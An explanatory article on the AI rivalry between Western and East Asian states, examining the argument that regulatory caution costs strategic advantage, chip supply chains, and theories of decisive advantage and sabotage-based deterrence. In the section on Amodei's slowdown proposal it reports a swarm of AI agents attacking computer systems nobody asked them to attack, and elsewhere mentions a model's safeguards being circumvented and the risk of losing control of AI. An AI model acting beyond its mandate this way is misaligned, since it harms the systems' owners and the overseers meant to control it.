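# AI competition between Western and East Asian states, and whether regulatory caution costs strategic advantage

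## The states being compared and how the rivalry arose

Western and East Asian states compete to develop artificial intelligence (AI), to supply the chips it runs on, and to use it in their economies and armed forces. The United States and China lead in most respects, and most writing on the subject covers only those two. The competition affects AI policy through a common claim, the race argument, that a side that restrains its AI will fall behind a rival that does not, and will lose more than it gains. Here, restraint means regulatory caution, which tries to reduce harm through legal limits or duties that delay, forbid or set conditions on building or using AI.

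*Western states* covers the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the members of the European Union, Australia and New Zealand. *East Asian states* covers China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Singapore is in Southeast Asia but is a useful comparison in surveys and in law. Both terms group states by region and culture, whereas a bloc is a group of states that act together on a given matter. Anyone who speaks of two sides in an AI race assumes that these groups are blocs, so it matters whether they do act together.

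### What AI systems do and what they need

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text, images and computer code. They answer questions, write software, find security flaws and increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks by operating other programs. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Developers train a model to predict pieces of its data, such as the next word in a text, by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Later rounds of training reward helpful answers and finished tasks.

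Training and running an AI model both take compute, the processing power of specialised chips. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as calling compute "arguably the single biggest driver of AI progress". An AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit close to the processor and feed it data quickly. A country that can make the processors but lacks the memory cannot finish many chips, a problem that the research firm Rhodium Group, in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, expects China to face. Developers also need data, skilled researchers and a great deal of electricity for the data centres that house the chips. Judging by who publishes at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, China produces far more of the top researchers than the United States, though many of them go on to work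 in America.

A developer that is behind can save effort through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told Ostrovsky that the gap between American and Chinese models would probably be wider without it. The leading American companies mostly keep their models' parameters secret and sell access over the internet, while Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nobody can later cut off a user who has downloaded one, which Rhodium Group gives as one reason these models appeal to users abroad.

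### From AlphaGo to Kimi K3

In March 2016, in Seoul, DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. DeepMind was a London company owned by Google, and Go has a long history in China, Korea and Japan. In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's critical history of the AI race idea, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, dates American fears of losing such a race to that plan. In 2021 a US national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, recommended much higher spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

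In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration imposed export controls on China covering the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Export controls forbid the sale of goods or services to certain countries, or require a license for it. Earlier American measures had targeted particular companies, such as the Chinese electronics maker Huawei, but the new controls applied to China as a whole. The US government has revised them several times since.

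On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that some in the industry called a "Sputnik moment". Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had said six months earlier that the company lacked chips, not money. More than half of the researchers behind the model had never left China to study or work, according to a Stanford analysis that Ostrovsky cites. Donald Trump took office on the day of the release and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended the decision with the race argument. He pointed to R1 and said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

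Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Moonshot promised to publish on 27 July. Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that developers in blind tests preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding, programming the parts of software that users see. Until then, Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average. However, the early rankings were based on a few hours of use, and K3 was not especially cheap, with a price close to that of Anthropic's mid-tier models.

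### East Asia and the American alliance

On the day K3 came out, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese initiative. The founders included Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. Japan and South Korea had joined a rival American grouping. China's declared partners in AI are thus mostly outside East Asia.

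The American grouping is Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals, which the US State Department launched in December 2025. Its seven founders were the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Israel, Singapore, Japan and South Korea, according to The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. Japan and the United States called their economic cooperation "an indispensable part of our Alliance cooperation" in the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Taiwan takes part but has not signed. It endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement with the United States, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

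This matches older military ties. The United States has defence treaties with Japan and South Korea, and it sells arms to Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. In November 2026, Japan and South Korea also signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists ten signatories. They include three of the United States' Asian partners from the comparison above, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but no EU members.

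Pax Silica is not binding, and analysts interviewed by the news service Science Business for *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* thought it largely symbolic. The San Francisco Declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Washington seems to have doubted that its partners would stay in its camp. In August 2026 Stanciuc, in *Pax Silica* (2026), described a draft American letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Kazakhstan, then the only country known to have joined both, prompted the letter.

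Trade is better evidence than declarations of how closely East Asian partners align with the United States, and that evidence is mixed. American rules now bar sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, which mainly affects South Korean firms because they make most of it. Yet foreign toolmakers still supply about three quarters of the Chinese market for chipmaking equipment, by Rhodium Group's estimate, and Japan's Tokyo Electron is one of the largest. A bill before the US Congress in 2026, the MATCH Act, would press Japan and the Netherlands to stop servicing controlled machines in Chinese factories, which suggests that they have not already agreed to do so. Rogowsky (2026), a trade economist, finds that the G7 countries in general struggle to form a common front on export controls because each has its own commercial interests and legal constraints. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are partners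 of the United States in AI, but they also do a good deal of business in China.

### The West and the question of regulation

Western states are closer to one another in security policy than East Asian states are, but they have disagreed publicly on AI regulation. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 governments signed a statement in favour of "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) reports that Vice President JD Vance attacked the EU's "excessive regulation" at the summit. Every other large power in both groups signed, including China and the EU. The Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* also lists Japan, Canada and Australia as signatories, and the law firm Pinsent Masons adds South Korea.

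The statement created no duties, so the list does not rank how strictly each country regulates. The British government said only that it signed what was in the national interest. The American position has stayed much the same. At the second Pax Silica summit, on 25 June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a further declaration, on "AI opportunity", and told governments not to approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he also criticised "digital sovereignty", the ambition to control every layer of the technology at home. The European Commission signed the original Pax Silica declaration on behalf of the EU that same day. Its announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), presents the signature as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty".

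The EU has joined the United States on supply chains but still sees their purpose differently. American federal policy on AI is also mainly voluntary, whereas the EU's AI Act imposes binding duties, although the EU has postponed some of them.

European governments also have their own reason to worry about dependence on American AI. In 2026 the American company Anthropic suspended its model Fable 5 for every user within days of launch, after someone found a way around its safeguards and an export-control measure forced a shutdown. Rhodium Group describes a backlash among middle powers, which realized they could lose access to a closed model overnight. An open-weight Chinese model does not carry that particular risk for a European or Japanese company.

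### TSMC and the Korean memory makers

The chip industry shows why counting by region is misleading. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the AI chips that American developers use, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC took 72.5% of global revenue from contract chipmaking, the business of making chips to other firms' designs. Samsung of South Korea had 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had 5.4%, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce reported in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026).

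The memory comes mainly from South Korea. In the same quarter, SK hynix took about 50% of revenue from high-bandwidth memory, Samsung about 33%, and the American firm Micron about 18%, as EconoTimes reported in *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). Japanese companies supply much of the equipment and many of the materials, including photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers use to print circuits.

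Another advanced TSMC factory in Taiwan would add to East Asia's chipmaking capacity, but it would also widen the American lead over China in compute. Most of the resulting AI chips would go to American companies, because since 2020 the United States has progressively cut Chinese designers of such chips off from foreign factories, leaving them to rely on domestic production. Chipmakers label generations of their process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced ones, and TSMC's capacity below 7 nanometres is more than eleven times what Huawei and SMIC have at 7, according to Rhodium Group. The United States already has about 75% of the computing power among the 500 biggest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to figures that Tanner and colleagues take from a United Nations scientific panel.

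Grouping states by region can also hide a shift between rivals. In the second quarter of 2026, Samsung's share of contract chipmaking slipped while SMIC's rose. The two changes largely cancel if both companies are counted as "East Asian," but grouping by alliance shows that China gained slightly on a partner of the United States. The gain was small, since much of SMIC's growth came from parts for personal computers and from the lesser chips that surround an AI processor.

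Taiwan and South Korea help the United States stay ahead of China, but they can charge for that help, so a gain for the alliance is not the same as a gain for the United States. Sales of DRAM, the standard type of working memory, rose 24.5% in the third quarter of 2026, to more than $192 billion, because North American cloud companies ordered more of it and prices went up. SK hynix's DRAM sales grew by 43%, as 박 (2026) reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. American firms got the memory they wanted but paid South Korean firms a great deal for it. TSMC kept about half of its third-quarter revenue as net profit, based on figures in 박's *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (2026). Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, cites supply-chain sources who say the company is asserting its bargaining power more and more openly.

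The American position in AI depends on keeping together a coalition that buys essential materials from China, its rival. Christopher Landau, the US Deputy Secretary of State, argued for alliances at the June summit on the grounds that no single country controls the whole AI supply chain, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). Rhodium Group finds that a coalition of the United States, the other G7 countries, South Korea, Taiwan and several more is well ahead in chips, but judges that China alone has a credible path to making nearly everything itself. China already supplies about 90% of the world's processed rare earths, according to Fortune's *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (2025), and Japanese, Korean and American manufacturers all need them.

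### Which comparison fits which question

Questions about frontier models, compute and military power mostly concern the United States and China, which have the leading developers and nearly all of the largest computing clusters. Other states matter here chiefly for what they supply, or refuse to supply, to either country. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are suppliers to the United States, so adding them to China's total would wrongly count them as US competitors.

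For public attitudes and everyday use of AI, it does make sense to compare the West with East Asia. If a shared culture makes East Asians readier to accept AI, the effect should appear in Japan and Taiwan as well as in China. A survey that covered only China could not separate the effect of culture from that of the political system. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are democracies with a free press, so including them allows that comparison. If the East Asian states differed widely among themselves, that would be evidence against the cultural explanation.

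Differences in regulation don't follow either division closely. The sharpest contrast in regulatory caution may be between the EU and the United States, both Western. If European rules drive an AI company out of business and its customers turn to an American competitor, Europe's loss does not necessarily benefit China.

The two comparisons need to be considered together because people arguing about the race often move from one to the other. Someone may note that people in East Asia are keen on AI, and conclude that China will overtake the United States. This uses a claim about four societies to support a claim about the laboratories and armed forces of one state. To justify that conclusion, one would have to show that public enthusiasm leads to wider use, and that wider use produces better models or a stronger military.

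## The argument that the cautious side loses

People who use the race argument rarely state all of it. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, sets out a version common in conversations about AI safety: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it cannot do so unless China does, China will not, and so America cannot. This version skips two steps. It does not explain what America would lose by falling behind, or why that would be worse than losing control of the machine. In full, the argument has five premises:

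1. Leading in AI brings a large and lasting strategic advantage, an improvement in a state's power to get its way against rivals.
2. One side, usually said to be the West, is more cautious than the other.
3. Caution slows the building or use of AI.
4. The rival would not slow down too, and is close enough to overtake.
5. The cautious side would lose more by falling behind than its caution protects.

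The conclusion is that the cautious side should loosen its restrictions. This conclusion depends on all five premises, but if one is false, a weaker conclusion often still holds. If leading in AI brings only a few months of higher profits, premise 1 is false. Slowing down would still cost money, but governments could weigh that cost as they do for rules on medicines or aircraft, because national survival would not be at stake. If the West is not the more cautious side, its present rules put it at no disadvantage, and the argument is only a reason not to become much more restrictive than its rival. If caution does not slow AI in general, some particular rules still might, and the argument supports loosening only those.

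Premise 4 can be false in two ways. If China would slow down too, the United States should try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China would carry on but is too far behind to overtake, the United States can slow down by less than the length of its lead and stay ahead. If only premise 5 is false, caution loses a country some advantage but is still worthwhile.

Someone who was 80% sure of each premise, and treated the premises as independent, would be only about 33% sure that all five were true. They aren't independent, though, because a bigger advantage from leading means a bigger loss from falling behind. A government might also reasonably act on a 33% chance of permanent defeat, but it would then have to take a similar chance of an AI catastrophe just as seriously.

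### The argument in Washington

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. When a reporter in Ireland asked President Trump about it the next day, he replied that the United States was leading China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that some regulation was needed but described none. He attributed the warnings to "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen".

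If the dangers won't happen, caution protects nothing, and premise 5 needs no further defence. But this gives anyone who thinks the dangers are real no reason to accept the premise. Trump had made the claim about winning before, saying in July that whoever won the race was "probably going to win. Period", the South China Morning Post reported. He stated premise 3 most directly in November 2025, when he blamed separate state rules for slowing American AI and asked for a single federal standard, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025).

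The argument has also affected policy. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, Trump cancelled an executive order on AI and cybersecurity hours before he was due to sign it, citing America's lead over China. Two weeks later he signed a slimmer version, which set up a voluntary programme for the government to test powerful new models 30 days before release, down from 90 in the earlier draft. The race argument seems to have weakened the safety measure but not stopped it.

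Other officials agree that the lead matters but disagree about what to do with it. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Reuters, cited in Qi, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wants to stay ahead, but in May he said that the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States was in front (Axios, *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*, 2026).

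Industry witnesses made this argument to Congress well before ChatGPT. In 2018 Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Senate that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor, later told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Both statements appear in Transformer's history of the race idea. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China, while Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the hearing and argues that countries competing to deregulate all end up less secure.

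Many of these witnesses had a financial interest in the argument. Transformer reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing, would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2017 Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) One official later concluded that the claim about China was a sales pitch. These interests are a good reason to look for evidence from people without them, though they don't make the premises false.

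*AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* is one of the fuller written statements of this argument. It comes from American Global Strategies, a consultancy founded by Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term. The paper argues that AI could soon matter more to national power than nuclear weapons or electricity did, that China is closing the gap in every relevant technology, and that overregulation is one of America's main handicaps. But people who accept the race argument can still disagree about trade. The paper opposes most export controls because they encourage Chinese firms to develop substitutes. Anthropic thinks the stakes are just as high but draws the opposite conclusion about chips, and in May 2026 it urged America and its allies to stop making it easier for China to catch up.

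### How much Americans care about leading

The American public is less committed to the race than its politicians are. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults in late June 2026 for *What Americans think about the global AI race*, published that July. Of those surveyed, 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI, 34% thought it somewhat important, and 22% thought it not too important or not at all important. Republicans and Republican leaners were more likely than Democrats and Democratic leaners to think it extremely or very important (54% to 34%). The gap was wider between people aged 65 and over (56%) and those under 30 (26%). More of the under-30s (36%) thought it mattered little or not at all.

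Trump's claim that America is ahead has not persuaded many people either. Only 12% thought the United States was ahead of China in developing AI, while 36% thought China was ahead, 18% called the two about equal, and a third were not sure. Pew's analysis doesn't cover whether people would accept weaker safety rules to lead, and a person can want both to lead and to have strict rules, so the 43% is not evidence of support for the race argument.

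### Slowing down without giving up the lead

Amodei accepts much of the race argument but rejects its conclusion. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). But he also thinks the danger from AI itself has grown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI now does much of the work of building its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. He proposes placing outside evaluators in every leading company, then setting common limits across companies in democratic countries, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

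The democracies would slow down only as much as their lead allows. To protect that lead, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

The American lead may be too short. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. But according to a US Commerce Department analysis cited by Axios, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind the American frontier. If China kept up its pace, a one-year American pause would more than erase that lead. The plan therefore depends on export controls widening the gap, on China agreeing to slow down, or on Chinese developers slowing anyway because they have fewer new American models to learn from. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was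 what to do if China chose not to slow down.

### Critics and the premises they deny

Academic criticism of the argument began early. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China published its plan to lead by 2030. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy, but they worried about the effects of racing and of talking about a race. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and make conflict between states more likely. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. This is mainly an objection to premise 5, since anyone comparing the two courses has to count the dangers of racing as well as the dangers of losing. *Killer Apps* (2019), from CNAS, another Washington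 think tank, argued similarly that the real danger for each country was that fear of falling behind would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, develop this objection for AI much more intelligent than people. A country that races might lose, since at most one can win. It might provoke a war, perhaps over Taiwan, if a rival feared an irreversible shift in power. Or humanity might lose control of the AI, and then it would hardly matter which country had built it. How much this weakens the race argument depends on how likely loss of control is, and Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree widely about that.

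Ó hÉigeartaigh later addresses premise 4 in an essay on what he calls "the most dangerous fiction". He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West. He writes that the race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces the passage.

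This is a better objection to the word "race" than to premise 4, which requires only that China would keep going. If the leader stops, another country can overtake it without trying to win. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, compares the United States to a sprinter and China to a marathon runner, but also thinks Beijing has no intention of slowing down. The claim that China isn't aiming at AGI has also become less certain. Thompson cites a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he was devoted to building AGI.

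Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, grants that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. However, he told Thompson that he doubts the most extreme form of premise 1, the idea that one country could gain a "decisive strategic advantage" large enough to dominate all rivals. He said nuclear security specialists find it hard to believe that superintelligent AI would let China disable America's nuclear forces.

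Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, rejects more of the argument than most. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he calls the claim that China would win if America slowed down "complete BS". He disputes premise 2, saying that China regulates AI more than Europe does. Its regulator has checked more than 700 models before release, and developers are liable for harm. He also disputes premise 3, saying these rules haven't slowed Chinese companies much. He doubts that being first brings lasting dominance, because even a very intelligent system needs time and experiments to discover anything new.

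Graylin's own figures partly weaken his argument. He says China spends $50–80 billion a year on AI, against more than a trillion in the United States, and scores within 2 or 3% of it on benchmark tests. If so, a lead is expensive and hard to keep, but China is also close enough to overtake the United States. His account of Chinese regulation contradicts American Global Strategies, which calls Chinese industries "very lightly regulated". Both may be partly right, since the consultancy was writing about industry in general and Graylin about AI models.

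The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts that there is a race but denies premise 3 for one kind of rule. It estimated in 2025 that safety rules like those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and that likely later demands would add perhaps another 1%. With ten times China's compute, America could still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best after paying for the safety rules, instead of ten times as large. Selling advanced chips to China, by contrast, might cut the compute advantage to about two to one. According to the post, rules on everyday use, such as Colorado's requirement for yearly impact assessments, are a greater concern because China hopes to win by applying AI widely. The estimate covers testing and disclosure rules, so it does not show that America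 would keep its lead through a slowdown on the scale that Amodei wants.

Several Chinese commentators see little difference between Amodei and his American opponents. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi, a reporter for the state-run Global Times, that officials want to keep American dominance, while companies talk of slowing down so that competitors can't catch up. Huxiu's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026) calls the proposal a Hongmen banquet, after a feast in Chinese history at which the host's side planned to kill the guest. The article argues that if a joint slowdown relied on model tests, monitoring of compute and outside verification, American industry standards could become the international rules and limit China's room to catch up. China could then either accept those terms or take the blame for refusing.

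Amodei's essay gives this reading some support, since he wants both a slowdown and tighter chip controls. The reading leaves out the disagreement about whether American companies should slow down at all. But it is right that Beijing is unlikely to join a slowdown designed to keep it behind, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to disprove premise 4 by negotiation.

### The same argument in Europe and East Asia

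European politicians make a version of this argument in which the rival is already ahead. In a September 2024 report to the European Commission on competitiveness, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, blamed part of Europe's weakness in technology on overlapping rules. He counted about 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. A year later he called for a pause in applying the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Europe has no lead to lose, so the fear is of slower growth and dependence on foreign suppliers, many of them American. Draghi's argument can therefore be right even if nobody ever gains a decisive strategic advantage.

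Japan's government also worried about falling behind when it prepared its AI law of May 2025, which relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. The government says it wants to make Japan the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI in. In South Korea, companies pressed for a delay to the AI Basic Act, arguing that it would burden them before their foreign competitors faced similar rules. The act took effect in January 2026, but the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

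In China, the argument is used against American proposals as well as domestic rules. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, rejected American calls to slow down. "Development is paramount," he said, and China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another". Faisal (2026) adds in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao wanted regulation to focus on making systems trustworthy.

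Statements like this give the other country's hardliners evidence for premise 4. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. At a meeting in Shanghai that month, according to Transformer, a Chinese participant complained that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. An American legislator who opposes a slowdown can now likewise quote Gao.

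## What strategic advantage from AI could mean

The race argument's first premise is that leading in AI brings a large and lasting advantage. People who accept this premise explain the advantage in different ways, and their explanations favour different countries. On the frontier account, a small lead grows because AI speeds up AI research. On the diffusion account, power goes to the state that spreads AI most widely through its economy. On the chokepoint account, power goes to whoever supplies something that others need and can't easily replace. A few months' delay at a leading laboratory could be disastrous on the frontier account but hardly matter on the diffusion account.

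### How a small lead could grow

The frontier account takes its main term, "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has this advantage if it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This standard is so high that the United States has not met it, despite being the strongest country in the world for decades.

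The mechanism starts with AI speeding up AI research, which companies say is already happening. Faster research produces a better AI model, which speeds up the next round. If this loop became strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more chips or human researchers, the result would be what Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calls a software-driven intelligence explosion. Tadepalli distinguishes two kinds of improvement. A more capable AI model can do more kinds of research task, but a developer with a fixed stock of chips has to spread them more thinly across those tasks. A more efficient AI model gets more research out of each chip, which has the same effect as adding researchers. In Tadepalli's model, gains in capability alone can't sustain an explosion.

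Acceleration makes a small lead matter. If AI capability doubles every year, a rival six months behind always has about 71% of the leader's level. But if each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so that the first takes twelve months, the next six and the next three, a rival six months behind on the same path has half the leader's level at month 18 and about a seventh of it at month 23. This curve reaches infinity at month 24, so real progress would have to slow before then. The frontier account assumes that the slowdown comes late. That is why *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a view on which even a small lead at the right moment becomes insurmountable.

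The leader would then have to turn better AI into power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the military route to work. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers and concludes that states with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it. The leader might also gain power peacefully, by coming to produce most of the world's output, a possibility Forethought examines in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, from a low base, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. But the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, and they don't dominate the world. The economic route would therefore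 work only if the leader's share kept growing and its rivals let that happen.

On this account, the winner is whichever state hosts the leading developer when the feedback loop begins. That would probably be the United States if software improvements alone are enough to reach superintelligence. Forethought thinks China has a better chance if superintelligence requires a massive industrial build-out.

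### Why the lead might not last

The loop may never become strong enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, although the data are thin and the models simplified. A shortage of compute might. Researchers test their ideas by running experiments, and if those experiments need more compute in proportion to the size of the largest training runs, a fixed stock of chips would stop the explosion. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. The review concludes that the productivity gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably getting close to it.

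Even a strong loop might not make the leader dominant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the argument for racing tends to assume that a state at some level of AI could defeat every rival just one level below. Progress may be more gradual. If AI systems came in numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have only an ordinary advantage over one at level 29. Dominance would then depend on whether a state could get far enough ahead while rivals were copying it.

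Copying takes fewer resources than inventing, and a follower can distil the leader's models through the same paid service that ordinary customers use, or steal them. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means being able to keep out the best-resourced states, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. But a thief still needs chips to run the model and skilled people to improve it, and a stolen copy goes out of date. In the accelerating example above, a rival would have to steal at ever shorter intervals to keep up. Theft is therefore a strong objection if AI progress is steady, but a weaker one if it is explosive.

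Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whose 2023 work Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, think it unlikely that any state will quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. On this view, armed forces need large numbers of drones and other weapons, and factories and robots improve more slowly than software. The usual reply is that AI would also help to design better chips and factories. That might shorten the delay, but a state would still have to build those chips and factories, probably in full view of its rivals.

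The leading state also has to keep control of its own AI. The speed of an intelligence explosion would create its lead but leave very little time for testing, which makes it more likely that no government ends up with the advantage.

Historical comparisons only weakly support the frontier account. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant cited the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Others replied that the Spaniards had many local allies and carried diseases to which their enemies had no immunity. The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change could be decisive, especially if it came as a surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that gradual progress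 could also produce such an advantage, then added a note saying the argument contained a big mistake. So the case for a decisive strategic advantage depends mostly on progress being explosive.

Modest doubt about whether racing would bring dominance can change what a state should do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple payoff table in which each side gets 3 if both hold back, while a side that races alone gets 4. A state then does better by racing even if its rival holds back. If the chance of dominance is low enough to cut the 4 to a 3, racing against such a rival is no better than holding back. They warn that only the order of the numbers is meaningful.

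### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that expected to lose everything would have a strong motive to stop the winner. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, builds a theory of deterrence on this motive. The theory is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states watch one another's AI projects. If one state seems close to producing AI that would let it dominate, the others disable its project, first by covertly spoiling training runs and, if that fails, by cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Since every state expects this, none tries to build such AI. To keep the arrangement stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments agree on clear steps of escalation, allow some transparency about data centres, and build them far from cities.

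Data centres are vulnerable to attack, and Clancy and Naugle's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that Iran has already targeted some with drones. It is harder to know when to strike. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM requires a state to act before any attack has happened. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives several reasons why governments might misjudge the moment. Satellites and trade records can reveal chips and buildings but not a better algorithm, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials. A breakthrough might also come faster than spies can report it, at any of a dozen or more laboratories. Washington could start a needless conflict if it believed that China was stockpiling chips for a superintelligence project when they were meant for ordinary cloud services. An agency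 that can see enough to judge a rival's progress can probably also steal the rival's work.

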